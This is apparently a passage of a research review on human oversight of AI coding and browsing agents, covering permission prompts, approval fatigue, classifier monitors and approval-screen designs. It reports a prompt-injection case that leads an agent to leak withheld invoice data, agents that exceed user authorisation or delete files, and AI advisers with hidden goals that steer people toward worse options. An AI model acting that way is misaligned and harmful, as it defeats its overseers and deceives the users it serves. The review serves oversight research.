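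Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 62% had either used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. These settings keep prompts from appearing, so they don't show that people read prompts carelessly, and the 97% approval rate covers only the prompts users still see.

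### One dangerous command per session

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which commands are dangerous. Anthropic therefore recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. This was a seeded error, a known error placed among real items to measure how many the overseer catches. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

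The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reported how many commands only one of the two had blocked, and the remaining figures in the table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
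| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, which resembles the decline in monitoring in the flight simulator. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the moment of the swap was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have differed from the others from the start, for example by clicking through faster.

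### Why the testers added so little

Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve each command would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone and 76 points more than the tester alone.

A second layer of checking is useful only for what the first layer misses. The classifier missed 116 commands, and testers caught 6 of them (5.2%). Their catch rate was almost three times as high, at 14.6% (137 of 937), for the commands that the classifier blocked, where they weren't needed.

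These shared misses explain only part of the result. If their failures had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands, and the total would have been 90.5%. The testers added so little mainly because they caught few dangerous commands of any kind.

Shared misses would matter much more with better overseers. A person who blocked 80% of all the commands would raise the total blocked from 89% to about 98% if their misses were unrelated to the classifier's, but would add nothing if the classifier had already blocked everything they caught. Because their overall catch rate is the same in both cases, it is a poor guide to what they add as a second layer.

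The 5.2% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 11% if the commands are treated as independent. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the study used. If there were only a few, one deceptive command could account for much of the overlap.

The table also combines judgements that the person and the classifier made separately. A person who knows that a classifier has already approved a command may check it less carefully, as the British mammogram readers seem to have done when the AI left a cancer unmarked. The real gain from adding a person would then be even smaller.

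### How much weight the experiment can bear

Anthropic published the experiment to justify a product change it had already decided on, and it benefits when customers leave its agent running for longer. The company reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested. None of this makes the figures wrong, and minor flaws in the study could not explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%. But the article is the company's summary of a study it commissioned, and it omits details that affect the interpretation of the results.

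The testers had no stake in the code, and a developer whose own files are at risk might read more closely. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which also gave them a reason to be careful. Their background is unclear, because the article's text calls them "professional testers" while its chart caption, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them developers. Willison, a software developer, accepts that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he notes that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

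A more serious omission is how often the testers rejected harmless commands. If they rejected 13.6% of those too, they couldn't tell harmful commands from harmless ones. If they rejected 3%, as Claude Code users do overall, they had some ability to tell them apart but still missed most harmful commands. The classifier's 89% block rate needs the same check. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' real sessions, so indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain the 89%.

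People did much better in a study of everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked those seven 59.6% of the time and approved 94.1% of the actions that the task required.

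Yan's participants had an easier job because they read descriptions in plain language, answered only 18 prompts, and saw an out-of-scope action in more than a third of them. The actions they approved were also not all dangerous. About 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. The results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, but they suggest that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on what people can catch.

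Showing people fewer prompts did not improve their judgement in Yan's experiment. For another group of 44, an AI model allowed eight of the harmless actions and left the other 10 actions to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants blocked 53.9% of the actions that went beyond the task, slightly less than the group that decided on every action. They didn't know that most of the remaining prompts deserved a refusal, and real users of such a filter may not know either.

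### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. An AI model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a live database. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent caused harm scoring 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

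These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what else the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though neither mode is safer. Anthropic did not publish the actual counts.

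Users also chose their own mode. People working on important live systems, where mistakes do more damage, may prefer manual approval, which would make the comparison overstate auto mode's advantage. But people may also use auto mode for longer tasks with more opportunities for harm, which would understate it.

Even a fair comparison of manual and auto mode would not show how often people read a harmful request and approved it. In manual mode, a user's broad approval rules still apply, so a harmful command could run without anyone seeing a prompt. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules. A company may still be able to use the comparison to learn which mode is safer in practice.

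### How practitioners decide

Salerno and colleagues' interviews and survey give some idea of how people respond to permission prompts. Of the 107 people who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. Many look at one feature, such as the file name (32%) or the command or title (25%).

About 77% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected ones. Adjusting attention to risk is a sensible way to ration effort, but it works only if a dangerous request looks dangerous or surprising at a glance.

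One third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of using an agent to work faster. Another interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something, so they let the agent generate it, tested that it worked and shipped it without reading it.

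These accounts probably understate the problem. The participants were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and self-reports can be wrong, as the pilots' were after the false engine fire. Salerno and colleagues consider the one-third figure a likely underestimate.

Salerno and colleagues also warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because the user may be tired or facing a deadline. People who want to be consulted don't necessarily scrutinize what they are asked to approve, either. Yan let a third group of 35 participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 out-of-scope actions they were asked about under those rules.

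### Commands that look harmless

Even an attentive user may not be able to tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including confirmed incidents, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent was running with automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; a few involved both. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. Because people rarely report the harmful commands they stopped, these counts don't show how often reviewers catch them. They do suggest that review fails more often because nobody checks the command than because the prompt misleads the person checking it.

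A classifier that reads the same text as the person can be misled in the same way, so adding one gives little protection against this kind of harm. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a standard clean-up command that removes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a settings file in the project. They tested auto mode on 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval. On a broader set of 682 risky tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%.

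Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with another company's model as the classifier, and auto mode's usual model might have done better. They were also promoting their own system, which runs each command in isolation and shows the effects to an AI approver. That system reduced harm on the hidden-damage tasks to 7.8%. Anthropic's experiment used commands whose text made the danger clear. Both the testers and the classifier might have caught fewer of them if the danger had been hidden.

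The classifier also makes mistakes on commands whose danger depends on what the user meant. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, auto mode missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't necessarily authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history.

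Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested auto mode on requests that deliberately left the target, scope or risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation, partly because it doesn't send file edits inside the project to the classifier. Of the actions the classifier examined, it missed 70% of those it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the harder requests, not to an error by the company. Their test dates from April 2026, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. In a later test by Apollo Research, a safety company working with Anthropic, the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

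Human review should help most when a request is ambiguous, because users know what they meant. The testers had little chance to use that knowledge, since the projects weren't theirs and the commands were dangerous whatever the task. The overlap table may therefore understate what an attentive owner of the code could catch. Anthropic described the early version of auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

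## What an approval screen shows the reviewer

The commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous as written, so an attentive tester could have caught them. Attention is not enough for some requests, because the danger comes from something the agent did several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

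Approving that request gives the auditor the raw data that the user wanted to withhold, even though each part of the request looks acceptable. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. To notice the problem, a reviewer has to connect the file with the rows it came from and with the user's original restriction, and an ordinary permission prompt shows neither. If reviewers catch few of these requests, the cause could therefore be missing information in the prompt rather than careless reading.

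### Four screens for the same kind of request

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions about an agent's proposals in email, cloud documents and procurement, for 960 decisions in total. Half of the proposals were unsafe.

The plainest screen gave a short description of the action. Another added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. A longer screen, the chronological log, also quoted the user's original instruction and listed everything the agent had done so far.

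The researchers designed the consequence screen themselves. It contained the same facts as the log but organized them around what the pending action would do. It quoted the user's restriction at the top. Just above the buttons, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. Reviewers could open the recorded steps behind that statement. The screen did not label the action a violation, so reviewers still had to compare the action with the restriction.

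| Screen | Unsafe proposals approved | Benign proposals approved | Median decision time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consequence screen | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the short description. Treating each decision as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 35 points. The true interval is wider because each volunteer made several decisions, but the benefit is probably real. General caution can explain only part of the drop, since benign approvals fell by just 4.2 points.

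The log added both the user's instruction and the agent's history, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. People supervising their own agents would presumably remember the instruction, so most of what they gain from a longer screen might come from the history. The short prompts might also work better for them than for these volunteers.

Reviewers also took longer when the screen showed more information. At the median speeds, 100 requests would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the consequence screen. That may be acceptable for a few payments a day, but hardly for a coding agent that sends several requests a minute.

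### The uncertain gain from rearranging the facts

Volunteers approved 29 of 120 unsafe proposals with the consequence screen and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for factors such as task type and workflow length, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the consequence screen lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the screen may have had no effect. They estimated that it lowered benign approvals by 1.7 points, which was also uncertain.

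The evidence for faster decisions is somewhat stronger. Volunteers decided about 5.4 seconds faster with the consequence screen (interval 0.1 to 11.0 seconds). They also answered more comprehension questions correctly (81.7% compared with 76.7%), but that difference could be due to chance.

The researchers did not preregister their analyses, or publicly commit to them before collecting the data, and they describe the results as exploratory. Unpaid volunteers with nothing at stake may also read differently from people whose own invoices are about to be sent. Because half of the proposals were unsafe, the volunteers had far more reason to look for problems than most users of an agent do.

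Rearranging the facts did not help with difficult cases in which the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such unsafe proposals with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may compress such a chain too much, and that a diagram of where the file came from might work better. These groups of cases are small, so the finding of no improvement is tentative and needs follow-up.

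The volunteers also saw only correct consequence statements. In real use, software would have to produce these statements from a record of the agent's actions. When the researchers tested their monitoring software separately, it detected 107 of 120 violations. With parts of the record missing, it detected only 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. A reviewer who relies on the statement could easily approve a violation that it leaves out, which would be an error of omission.

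The same software helped more when it could block actions by itself. Across 120 runs with malicious content, one agent carried out unauthorised actions in 52 without the block and in 6 with it. With the block, the agent completed four fewer tasks across 120 harmless runs. The researchers propose, but did not test, sending a person the cases that the software cannot decide, along with a statement of what evidence is missing.

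### When an explanation lowers over-reliance

A statement of consequences is a kind of explanation, and older experiments give reason to be careful with explanations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, reports studies with 1,626 people, who judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered law school admission questions. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that supported the answer.

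The study used items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights supporting its answer reached 88%. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so gains on its correct answers offset losses on its errors.

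The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on these reviews on their own, and so learned to discount it. Participants were told after each item whether they had been right, which would have helped. Someone approving an agent's actions rarely gets such feedback.

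The highlights were of limited use for checking an answer, because a genuine passage can support the wrong one. A negative review may contain a few kind words, for example, so a person still has to do the whole task of reading the review to find out whether the answer is wrong.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) changed that relationship in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They ran the five studies that *AI Watchdog* summarises. People had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a line from the start to the exit the AI had chosen, and the line passed through a wall when the AI was wrong.

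In the 340-participant study that compared levels of difficulty, the line reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes, which measured 50 by 50 squares. Solving one of those alone takes a long search, but checking whether a drawn line crosses a wall is much easier. People could solve the smallest mazes easily themselves, so the line saved them almost no effort. The researchers had also expected a benefit in the medium mazes but did not find one.

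Their other studies supported the same account. Over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to read, and it fell when correct answers paid more. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and that over-reliance is therefore not an unavoidable habit. In simplified form, checking is worth the effort when

probability that the AI is wrong × benefit of catching the error > cost of checking.

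A better screen may achieve less in ordinary use than in an experiment because unsafe requests may be much rarer. The consequence screen cut decision time by about 14% compared with the log. If the share of unsafe requests falls from one in two to one in 100, the expected benefit of checking each request falls to a fiftieth. A 14% time saving can't make up for that, although a very large possible loss might still justify checking.

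The mazes were also an unusually favourable test of explanations, because every wrong answer came with a line that visibly broke the rules, and anyone who followed it carefully would find the error. An agent that has misunderstood a task, however, can give a consistent, readable account of its work that omits the mistake. Making an explanation easy to check therefore helps only if checking it can expose the error.

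### False confidence from agent traces

Many agents display a trace, a record of their plans and actions with screenshots or summaries. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of how people use traces to check an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

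In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the correct figure.

The team then tested several ways to summarise a trace. Participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's approach seemed reasonable. A flowchart of its steps may have encouraged this. Participants correctly judged 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. But each summary was tested on different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

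For the last study, the team built an interface that linked such a checklist to the full trace. Each participant judged four of the agent's answers with the new interface and four with an ordinary trace, and half the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% without it, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting answers that were right.

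When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect on confidence was larger, judging by the average ratings of accepted answers.

| Confidence in answers that participants accepted (1 to 7) | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answer was right | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Answer was wrong | 3.64 | 4.82 |

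With the ordinary trace, people were less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the right ones, so a supervisor could have used low confidence to pick answers for a second check. With the new interface, that difference disappeared. The evidence is thin, since participants accepted only 11 wrong answers with each interface and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero. It is still a reason not to judge a review tool by how confident its users feel.

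Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. They suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. Hossain and colleagues avoided this problem by basing their consequence statements on recorded actions rather than on the agent's description of them. Their volunteers' confidence ratings also matched the outcomes slightly better with the consequence screen than with the log. But the measure they used improves when people make more correct decisions, as well as when their confidence is better judged, so the result doesn't show that the screen made people better at knowing when they were wrong.

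A passing test can have the same effect as a green tick. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automated checks didn't detect. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee correct code.

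Participants left the defect in place in 43 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of those, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. They readily noticed defects that made the checks fail, so the check results seem to have guided how closely they looked.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one of the hidden defects and missed the other, and they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the one they fixed. They may have given the higher rating because they remembered finding something. Tasks took 10.8 minutes when participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't, but the longer time includes the repair.

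Seeing a failure may make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after one in which the checks had failed. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed one of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the result needs repeating.

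### Rules that users write in advance

If people judge poorly at the moment of approval, they could instead set policies in advance. A user can write, for instance, that the agent may never delete anything, and the system then applies that policy without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fourteen let users write policies, and 15 asked for approval while the agent worked.

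Wang and colleagues argue that people who state their intent directly are more reliable than a language model that has to infer it. They cite the wide adoption of both methods as support. But the fact that companies chose to build these methods doesn't show that they make users safer, and Wang and colleagues also describe current forms of human involvement as broken. They point out that many products accept rules in ordinary language and then rely on the agent's own model to follow them, so an attack that misleads the model can also defeat the rules.

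Yan's experiment from August 2026 tested whether standing rules protect people better than deciding on each action separately. Participants who wrote rules blocked 97 of the 245 actions that went beyond the task, or 40%, while those who decided on every action blocked 60%. The adjusted difference was 20.1 points, with an interval from 8.1 to 32.1. Rule-writers also did worse than the group whose requests an AI model had filtered, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

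The agent carried out 148 of these actions. Only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and participants approved the rest when asked.

Selection explains part of the high approval rate on those prompts, because people who chose "never" for a category had removed the requests they were most likely to refuse. Selection can't explain the overall result, though, because the 97 blocked actions include the 31 that "never" rules stopped automatically. The way Yan recruited participants doesn't seem to explain it either. She added people to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, but the gap was 25 points among the original participants, only 16 of whom had written rules.

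It is unclear why rule-writers approved more. Setting up a rule may make people feel that they have already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. Participants in every group reported a strong sense of control, including the group that blocked the least.

People's answers also changed when a real request appeared. Before the simulated day began, participants said whether they would want the assistant to take particular actions. Rule-writers later received prompts for 56 out-of-scope actions they had said it should never take, and approved 24 of them. This complicates Wang and colleagues' argument, since the same person had directly expressed two different intentions.

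In this small sample, firm rules stopped a larger share of out-of-scope actions than "ask me" did. The system blocked 31 of 46 (67%) where participants had chosen "allow" or "never", while participants refused only a third of those they were asked about. But people who choose firm rules may be more cautious to begin with, and "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the task required. Choosing "ask me" was not unreasonable, because participants could not know in advance that every request to read private data would turn out to be unnecessary.

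Participants who wrote rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. They spent 129 seconds on permissions, including the time to set up the rules, while those who approved each action spent 142 seconds. This difference could be due to chance. Savings might add up over weeks of use.

A firm rule also works only if the software recognises the actions it covers. Yan set the categories by hand for the experiment, but separately tested a language model that assigned them from each tool's description. With a simulated "never" rule, the model let through 14% of the tools the rule should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Asking the user whenever the model was unsure lowered the 14% to 11%, but returned those decisions to the user.

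## Experts working with an AI that argues for an answer

Most of the experiments described so far asked people to judge something that had a right answer, such as whether there was an engine fire or whether the agent had permission to send the file. Experts also face questions with more than one reasonable answer, such as which statistical method to use. An AI agent that helps with the work may argue for one of those answers.

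Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial of how often experts go along with an agent on judgment calls. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, gave data and a coding agent, Claude Code, to 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what. Each specialist spent about an hour on the task.

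The data came from an invented farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service. The analysts had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%.

The analysts had to make four choices to get an estimate. They could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, as Turner explains in *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026). They could compare the farms' results directly, adjusting for other differences between the farms, or compare how much the results had changed over time. They also had to decide which farms the estimate should cover and how to weight the data.

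For each choice, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour, and a fifth toss did the same for the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its position. The analysts did not know that the agent had been assigned a preference.

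### How often the analysts agreed

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical choices, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. The rate ranged from 81% for which farms to cover to 92% for how to measure productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

An agent's support for an option, rather than for the alternative, raised the chance that an analyst would choose that option by 72 percentage points. To interpret this figure, suppose that the analysts followed the agent in 72% of choices and decided the other 28% themselves. They would agree with the agent on half of those by chance, so they would agree with it on 86% of choices overall.

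Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts who had already stated a preference before the agent made its case switched 60% of the time when it disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. A coin toss decided whether the agent agreed, so the difference is good evidence that the agent changed people's minds and didn't just guide those who had no opinion.

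Experience did not clearly protect the analysts the way it had protected some radiologists. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. But the trial had only 50 participants, all specialists, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### A weaker effect on the final recommendation

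The agent had less influence when it argued for a particular recommendation. Of the analysts whose agent favoured extending the service, 54% recommended doing so, compared with 36% of those whose agent favoured ending it. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports a p-value of 0.037 for the effect on the recommendation without adjustment, and 0.069 in the main analysis, which adjusted for the analysts' characteristics. Both came from one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double them to about 0.07 and 0.14, so the agent's arguments at this stage may have had no effect.

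The researchers attribute this to the analysts having an estimate by this point to compare with the board's threshold. But the agent had already influenced the choices behind that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service using only the agent's assigned preferences on the four earlier choices, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. The sample is small, so the prediction might work less well for other analysts.

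If the pattern holds, a manager who checks only whether the recommendation follows from the estimate would miss most of the agent's influence. The recommendation could follow from the estimate even if another defensible method would have put the estimate on the other side of the threshold.

### Whether the analysts made a mistake

Whether this was automation bias depends on how much weight the agent's view deserved, which is unclear. Both options were defensible, so following the agent did not lead anyone to a wrong answer. TecnoAndroid argues that people can accept a convincing, methodologically sound argument without giving up their intellectual independence. The analysts also had no reason to suspect that the agent's preferences were random. If they assumed that a capable model had chosen an option on the merits, its preference was a reason to choose that option too.

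However, most of these analysts would apparently have made the opposite choice from the same data if the coin had landed the other way. That is harmless in someone who has considered both options and is indifferent between them, but harder to defend in people who had stated a preference and gave it up after hearing an argument for only one side. As specialists, they could have worked out the best case for the other side or asked the agent for it.

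The results therefore show that the analysts deferred to the agent, but not that they were wrong to do so. The usual measures of over-reliance cannot determine whether they were, because those measures require a correct answer to compare against.

The deference could still cause problems when many people use the same model. In the trial, coin tosses spread the agents' preferences across both options. A commercial model may favour the same option each time, so ten research teams using it could reach the same conclusion and appear to confirm one another. The researchers are particularly concerned about AI safety research, where agents already run experiments and people are supposed to provide an independent check.

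AI agents may well bring their own preferences to such work. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) tested whether agents analyse identical numbers differently when the description of the problem changes, and found that some do. It also notes that an analyst who uses prior knowledge may reach a better answer, so a preference is not always a defect.

An ordinary agent would probably have less influence than the agents in this trial, because the researchers strengthened those agents' preferences to measure their effect. The trial also used a single task, and the analysts had no stake in the invented cooperative. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This matters little for an effect as large as 72 points, but it is another reason for caution about the result for the final recommendation.

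### What the analysts said about their choices

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The agent had influenced these analysts about as much as those who acknowledged its leading role, so asking people whether a decision was their own would not have identified the ones who had deferred.

When the analysts justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The others may still have known where their reasons came from, since people who are asked to justify a method normally explain why it is suitable and don't say who suggested it. Some of the arguments were presumably also standard ones that a specialist would already know. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded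 the analysts or they simply went along with it.

The omission matters even if the analysts knew where their arguments came from. Someone reading the justifications would usually see no sign that an agent had supplied the reasoning, so a second reviewer might give the analysis too much credit as independent human judgement.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a study by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about financial or emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Each decision was designed to have one best option and three inferior ones. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option, which raised the odds that people would prefer an inferior option roughly five- to eightfold.

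In the financial decisions, 98% of people called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 87% for the adviser with a hidden goal and 79% for the one that also used established influence tactics. Satisfaction was slightly lower when the advice was bad, but far too high to serve as a warning. The two advisers with hidden goals were trying to mislead people, whereas the analysts' agent had to be honest, so the two experiments measure different kinds of influence.

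### Faster work and fewer serious errors

The agent also seems to have helped the analysts. The 50 who used it took a median of 65 minutes, and three (6%) made serious errors in method or code. Another 11 analysts, who chose to work without an agent, took a median of 90 minutes, and six (55%) made serious errors.

The difference in errors is too large to explain by chance, but the agent may not have caused all of it. The analysts chose whether to use an agent, and those who worked without one had less experience on average. A fair comparison would have required assigning the analysts to the two groups at random.

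Even so, the result is a reason to think deference can have benefits as well as harms. An agent could prevent coding mistakes while also influencing analysts' choices on questions that have no right answer. A team might reasonably accept some of that influence to avoid mistakes, particularly if it reruns the analysis with the options the agent argued against. If the conclusion changes, the team at least knows that the conclusion depends on those choices.

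凤凰网 reports that the researchers suggested having the agent present the best arguments for both sides or ask for the user's view first. The trial gives some reason to doubt that asking first would help, since analysts who had already stated a view still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Stating a view first did not help physicians catch a failing AI's errors either.

### Showing people both arguments

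Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had already tested the first suggestion on questions that have correct answers. Their work is part of scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people or weaker AI systems reliably check more capable AI systems. They studied how well such methods work when the overseer knows that the AI is usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered each question on their own, discussed it with GPT-3.5, an early chat model, and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose each person's four questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered three correctly. Half of the participants also read the model's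 arguments for both answers before the discussion.

Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after the discussion. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. The following table shows why. Its counts are calculated from the overall accuracy, except for the number of wrong answers that participants overcame.

| | Model's direct answer right (576) | Model's direct answer wrong (192) |
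|---|---|---|
| Participant finally right | about 473 | 72 |
| Participant finally wrong | about 103 | 120 |

The catch rate was 38% and the false rejection rate about 18%. When participants departed from the model's answers, they gained 72 correct answers and lost about 103.

Even the 38% figure overstates their ability to catch errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model supported the correct answer during the discussion, although it had got the question wrong earlier. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions in the model's claims or pieced together the right answer from its replies to different questions. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may fail with a more capable model whose mistakes are consistent.

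Participants who saw both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, they did significantly better on the questions the model got wrong, with no sign of a comparable drop on those it got right. However, the probabilities they gave for their answers were less accurate on average. They moved less towards the model's answer, and because the model was usually right, greater confidence in it generally made the probabilities more accurate.

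The analysts' choices had no right answer, so weaker influence from the agent might itself be an advantage. The study supports showing both sides, but it did not test choices without a right answer, and an agent with a preference might argue one side better than the other.

### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

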